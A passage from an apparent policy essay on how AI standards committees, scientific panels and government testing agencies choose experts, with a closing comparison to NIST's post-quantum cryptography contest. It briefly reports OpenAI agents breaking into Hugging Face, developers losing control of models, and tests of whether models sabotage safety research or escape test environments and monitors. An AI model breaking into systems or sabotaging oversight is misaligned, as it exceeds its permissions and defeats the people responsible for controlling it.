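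Minority members also use witnesses to support policies they already favor. At a hearing in July 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, discussed the need for strong federal testing of AI with Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy specialist at Vanderbilt University, according to the committee. Cantwell already supported federal testing, having sponsored a bill two years earlier to give the government's AI testing institute a basis in law, though Ramzanali may have given her better arguments for it.

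Evidence of influence would be more convincing if a legislator adopted something that departed from her earlier position, or if a draft changed after the hearing in a way that only one witness had suggested. Hawley's bill could provide such evidence. As he announced it, the bill would make developers liable for reckless design, so a victim would have to show that the company had acted recklessly. Ohm recommended strict liability when an AI agent causes death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure, which would apply even if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. If Hawley replaced recklessness with strict liability for those harms, Ohm could fairly claim to have changed the bill, unless the senator's staff had planned the change before inviting him.

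## How standards bodies and official scientific panels choose members

Legislators can ignore a witness, but members of a standards committee write the text that companies follow, sometimes for years. Official scientific panels have less power, though governments set them up intending to rely on them. These bodies find their experts in four main ways.

| Method | Who chooses | Example | What tends to go wrong |
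|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation by interested parties | National standards bodies, which send people whose employers pay | The European committee writing standards for the AI Act | Companies that can afford many delegates gain influence |
| Appointment against published criteria | Officials who pick from a pool of applicants | The EU and UN scientific panels on AI | The rules balance countries better than disciplines |
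| Appointment by an agency | A department's political leaders | The US government's AI testing centre | Leaders change with politics |
| Open competition | The organiser, after anyone who wishes has attacked the entries | The American contest for post-quantum encryption | It works only where people can recognise a successful attack |

### Delegation by interested parties

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards in a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Each country has a single member in ISO, usually its national standards body, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). In 2021, Europe's equivalents, CEN and CENELEC, set up a committee called JTC 21, which now writes standards for the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission has approved one of these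 standards, the law presumes that a company following it complies with the matching part of the Act.

People usually join JTC 21 through a national standards body, which charges a membership fee, and they pay for their own travel. A multinational can join in every country where it has a branch. This system suits standards for plugs and screws, because their manufacturers know what is practical. But the AI Act's standards also cover non-discrimination and other fundamental rights, in which software companies have no special expertise.

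CEN and CENELEC do not publish lists of participants, and their code of conduct tells members not to reveal one another's identity or employer. For *Bias baked in* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory tried to identify the members of JTC 21 by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned it, then adding a few from other people's posts and conference profiles. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

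The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete. The Commission told the group that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people on the list were members, corporations and consultancies supplied between 39 percent of them (if none of the missing 57 worked for such firms) and 68 percent (if all did). The group saw no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants have an obvious reason to advertise their membership.

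In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry was in the majority and called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical" (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21 had sent its members.

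Both counts could be correct if the questionnaire classed consultants as independents. Corporations would then account for 54 of the campaign group's 143 people, or 38 percent, and everyone else for 62 percent. The Commission didn't define "independents" or give a response rate, so a reporter should ask how the questionnaire classed consultants before quoting either figure. The group's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office, and consultants don't have to name their clients.

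A headcount also doesn't show whether members are coordinating. One experienced participant described people from seven countries raising their hands to make much the same point: "In fact, you realise they all have the same line manager." By Goldman's reasoning, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion, but a chair looking for consensus would see agreement among seven countries. A secretariat could correct for this by counting employers as well as countries.

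Consumer groups, trade unions, environmental groups and small businesses each have an official representative in European standard-setting. The EU helps to fund these representatives, giving the trade unions' one an average of €366,000 a year for work on all standards, not only those on AI. The four representatives cannot vote, but national delegations can. A Microsoft employee regularly headed at least three of these delegations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Heads of delegation must present the position their national committee agreed, but those committees are not very balanced either. Only two of the 89 members of Britain's committee came from civil society.

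Commission officials told a JTC 21 meeting in November 2025 that the committee's long delays came largely from a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). This seems to undercut the usual defence of industry's role, which is that companies have the technical knowledge. CEN and CENELEC explained the delays more gently in slides published by the Council of the EU, saying that consensus takes time and that many of the experts were new to drafting standards.

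The two explanations point to different skills. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) says that multinationals do most of the work because they can sustain teams of experienced people, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep up. Someone can be very good at committee procedure without having tested a model. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* similarly says that SC 42's members are general standards organisations, which mostly lack the deep AI expertise of a government safety institute.

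The workload favours people with time to spare. ETUC reported that a draft on risk management drew more than 1,300 comments and one on quality management more than 1,100. In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to have a small group of "already-active experts" finish the six most delayed drafts. They also allowed the committee to skip the final vote on a draft if the public consultation went well (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

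The leaders of several standards projects objected that handpicked drafting groups broke CEN and CENELEC's own rules, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CEN and CENELEC answered that the working groups and the public could still comment. But the most active experts tend to be those whose employers pay them to take part, so handpicking the groups probably strengthened an advantage large companies already had.

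Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, that the Commission had allowed this without enough transparency. In November 2026 she found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open (European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026)). The Commission had argued against applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. This requirement would exclude everyone who works for an AI provider. That is a good reason not to apply it to the committee, but it doesn't justify hiding who employs the members.

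### A dispute over the meaning of "risk"

The choice of members can affect a standard's content. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its use of AI. A Microsoft employee edited it in SC 42 and later became its editor in JTC 21. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that large American technology companies pushed for Europe to use the standard to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules.

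ISO/IEC 42001 fitted the EU AI Act badly because the standard is about organisations, while the Act is about products. The standard also defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act defines it as risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

In a hypothetical case, a company learns that its recruitment software unfairly rejects disabled applicants. Fixing it would cost €200,000, and the company sees a 10 percent chance of a lawsuit that would cost it €1 million. If it considers only the risk to itself, its expected loss is €100,000, less than the cost of the fix, so it leaves the software alone. Under the Act's definition, the harm to the applicants counts even if none of them sues.

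The anonymous expert said nobody had challenged the definition in SC 42 until it caused trouble in JTC 21. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 then delayed work on the quality standard by more than a year. JTC 21 wrote its own standard, EN 18286, and the Commission ruled the international one unsuitable for this part of the Act. On October 19, 2026, the Commission announced that it had listed EN 18286 in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect. It was the first AI Act standard to be listed, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. National bodies had voted 21 to 0, with five abstentions, to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 in Europe, but as a general management standard that doesn't cover all of the Act's requirements.

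It is hard to say how much of this was due to membership. JTC 21 had consumer and union representatives, and someone from the small-business organisation chaired the working group, but many company experts sat on both committees, so the membership only partly changed. The Commission may have made more difference, because it had officials in the room and could refuse to approve the result. Companies also may not have chosen the original definition to weaken European law, since a standard about running an organisation would naturally define risk from the organisation's side. Better evidence about the effect of membership is that for years nobody in SC 42 seems to have minded that definition.

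A similar choice is coming on security. ETUC reported that by late 2025 SC 42 was drafting a standard on red teaming. Safety researchers and infosec practitioners use that term for different tests. If only one group helps write the standard, a company could meet it without doing the tests the other group means.

### Appointment against published criteria

The EU's scientific panel advises the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models, and one of its jobs is to warn the office about systemic risks. Applications opened in June 2025, and the Commission announced the 60 members on June 1, 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). They serve for two years in a personal capacity.

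No country may have more than three nationals on the panel, and the Commission preferred the underrepresented gender when candidates were equally qualified. A member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The European Commission's (2025) call for applications also required candidates to declare any interest that might seem to compromise their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives. These declarations are public, which makes the panel much more open than JTC 21.

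The rule on countries had its intended effect. The European Commission's published list includes at least one person from each of the 27 EU countries, one each from Norway and Iceland, and 11 from elsewhere. Seven countries have the maximum of three members.

But people from different countries may have learned the subject in the same place. According to the University of Cambridge, five members of the panel belong or used to belong to one research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They are Irish, Italian, Spanish, Austrian and Finnish, so a count by nationality shows no overlap.

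The panel's rules cover disciplines in less detail. The Commission names eight areas of expertise. Two concern cybersecurity, and none is specifically about biology, though one covers misuse. The list of members gives nationalities but not fields, so counting the security specialists means reading 60 biographies. At least two members work on biosecurity: Jassi Pannu, the physician who testified to Congress in 2025, and Cassidy Nelson.

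Selectors who ignore applicants' fields can easily leave a field out. If one in 50 qualified applicants were a virologist, a panel of 60 chosen this way would have no virologist about 30 percent of the time (0.98⁶⁰), and a panel of 40 about 45 percent of the time. If a panel had only one virologist, no other member could tell when she was wrong.

The ban on company ties keeps out the people who know most about unreleased models. The Commission partly made up for this with a separate Advisory Forum, whose 174 members come from civil society, academia and industry (MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026)). Having two bodies seems better than JTC 21's arrangement, in which the same people supply technical advice and defend their employers' interests.

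Some members also have work that comes close to what the ban covers. Marius Hobbhahn sits on the panel and runs Apollo Research, which OpenAI named as an embedded evaluator five months after his appointment. The rule, as Agence Europe quotes it, covers a member's own contracts but doesn't mention those of the organisation he leads. Excluding every evaluator who works with AI companies would remove many of the people who have studied their models, so it is probably wiser to keep them and have them withdraw from decisions about those companies. The issue is already relevant to the panel's work. On October 9, 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, less than three months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

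The United Nations chose its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in a similar way but on a larger scale. According to the United Nations, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for 40 places. Three UN bodies, including UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, reviewed the applicants, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Secretary-General Guterres then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly, which appointed them on February 12, 2026.

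The United States asked for a recorded vote, and the Assembly also heard an objection that the panel overreached the UN's mandate (UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). Such a vote can show which governments accept a panel, but diplomats are not qualified to judge whether a candidate understands reinforcement learning.

Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts* reported that applicants' fields included cybersecurity and public health, but the members' fields may be narrower. Geography also strongly influences who is chosen for a panel this size. According to IISD, the United States had two nominees and Saint Kitts and Nevis, with around 50,000 people, had one. Choosing only the 40 most knowledgeable people would be unlikely to produce this distribution, but the panel also has to persuade governments that distrust American and Chinese experts, and having members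 from many places helps it do that.

### Appointment by an agency

An agency that employs its own experts can test a model immediately instead of waiting for a panel to meet. But it can lose those experts quickly, as has happened at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce.

In March 2024 VentureBeat, citing anonymous sources, reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to NIST's AI Safety Institute, founded in late 2023. Christiano had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, and had founded the Alignment Research Center. The objectors reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism could compromise NIST's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has put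 a lot of money and people into AI risk. The following month the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Christiano the institute's head of AI safety.

The reported complaint was about Christiano's beliefs and associates, and had little to do with his competence. Holding a belief is not a conflict of interest in the way that owning shares is. An agency would lose much of the alignment field if it refused to hire anyone convinced that AI is dangerous, and many good machine-learning researchers if it refused to hire skeptics. The staff's concern about his associates was stronger, because a new head may recruit people he already knows and trusts. Public criteria for the job, like those for the EU panel, would have given both sides something specific to argue about, but readers had only one outlet's account of what unnamed people had threatened to do.

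The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, while staff feared layoffs. According to Fortune (2025), she wrote that no other group in the US government could match the institute's technical skill. She was praising her own team, but few other agencies were testing frontier models then. That June, the Commerce Department announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

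A second dispute over an appointment followed in April 2026. The department had picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, but replaced him during the hiring process with Chris Fall, who had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction (The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026)). The administration was in conflict with Anthropic over several matters that year, so Burns's work there may have counted against him, but the official's explanation neither confirms this nor rules it out.

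Fall resigned in July, after three months. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST only weeks earlier, took over as acting head, Axios reported. Neither Fall nor Raman built his reputation on testing AI models. That matters less if the specialists under the head stay and can publish their findings.

Budd (2026), the Republican senator who had chaired the hearing on AI success stories, wrote to two White House officials in June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He also pointed out that a recent executive order had given instructions to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The NSA has excellent cryptographers and information security specialists, but it rarely discloses its evidence. If testing moves there, the government may be better informed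 while journalists and committees know less.

The new names suggest which disciplines each government wants. When Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change was therefore most likely to disadvantage researchers who study discrimination and free expression. Alignment researchers still had a place, since the institute treated loss of control as part of security and went on to test whether models would sabotage safety research.

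In the United States the change favoured business. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the government. But an agency's name is weak evidence of what its staff do. A count of employees by discipline before and after each change would be much better evidence, and neither government seems to have published one.

### Open competition

NIST has also shown that a standards body can settle some technical questions without deciding whose opinion to trust. In 2016 it invited anyone to submit encryption and signature methods that could withstand attack by a quantum computer. It received 82 entries by the November 2017 deadline and accepted 69 as complete. Each came with a full public description, and NIST asked everyone to try to break them.

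Researchers broke some entries within weeks. NIST kept 26 for a second round and 15 for a third. In 2022 it chose four, including the methods that became the lattice-based standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

Two of the best-known candidates to fail were broken late in the process. Rainbow, a signature method, was one of the seven finalists when Ward Beullens showed in February 2022 that he could recover a secret key for its smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. That summer Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven, in Belgium, broke SIKE, an encryption method NIST was still considering. Their program took about an hour on a single processor core and used a 1997 theorem that SIKE's designers had not thought to apply.

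Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE took rare skill to find, but anyone could check it by running the program and seeing the secret key come out. So nobody had to rule on whether they were more eminent than the people who designed SIKE. In Goldman's terms, the attack turned an esoteric question into an exoteric one. It would have counted just as much if a student or an AI model had found it.

The method is weaker when nobody finds a flaw. Suppose an entry has a 50 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and each competent team has a 5 percent chance of finding that flaw if it exists. If three teams independently find nothing, the chance that the entry is flawed drops only to 46 percent. If 40 teams find nothing, it drops to 11 percent. A competition therefore needs many attackers, and they need different training because, as SIKE shows, specialists can study an entry for years and miss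 an idea from another branch of mathematics.

An open contest still depends on the organiser's judgment. NIST's staff had to choose among methods that nobody had broken, weighing speed, size and how well researchers understood the underlying mathematics. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer who had submitted entries himself, sued for records of the NSA's part in the process. An open contest also counts only the attacks that people reveal. A spy agency that breaks an entry has good reason to keep that secret. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were withholding their methods for attacking cryptography already in use.

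Some claims about AI would suit this kind of contest. If a company says its safeguards stop a model from writing attack code, its test environment can contain an agent, or its monitor catches sabotage, outsiders can try to prove it wrong, and it is usually easy to tell when they succeed. The company would have to give them access, as NIST's contestants did by publishing their designs. It would also have to keep the contest running, because a new model may fail where the old one did not.

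An open contest can't test most of the other steps in a risk claim, such as whether a terrorist group will try to start an epidemic, how hospitals would cope, or what goals a model several generations from now will have. In biology, publishing a successful demonstration that a model helps people make a dangerous virus might also help someone make one. A standards body could let anyone test its claims about safeguards, but it would still need a virologist and a way to choose one.
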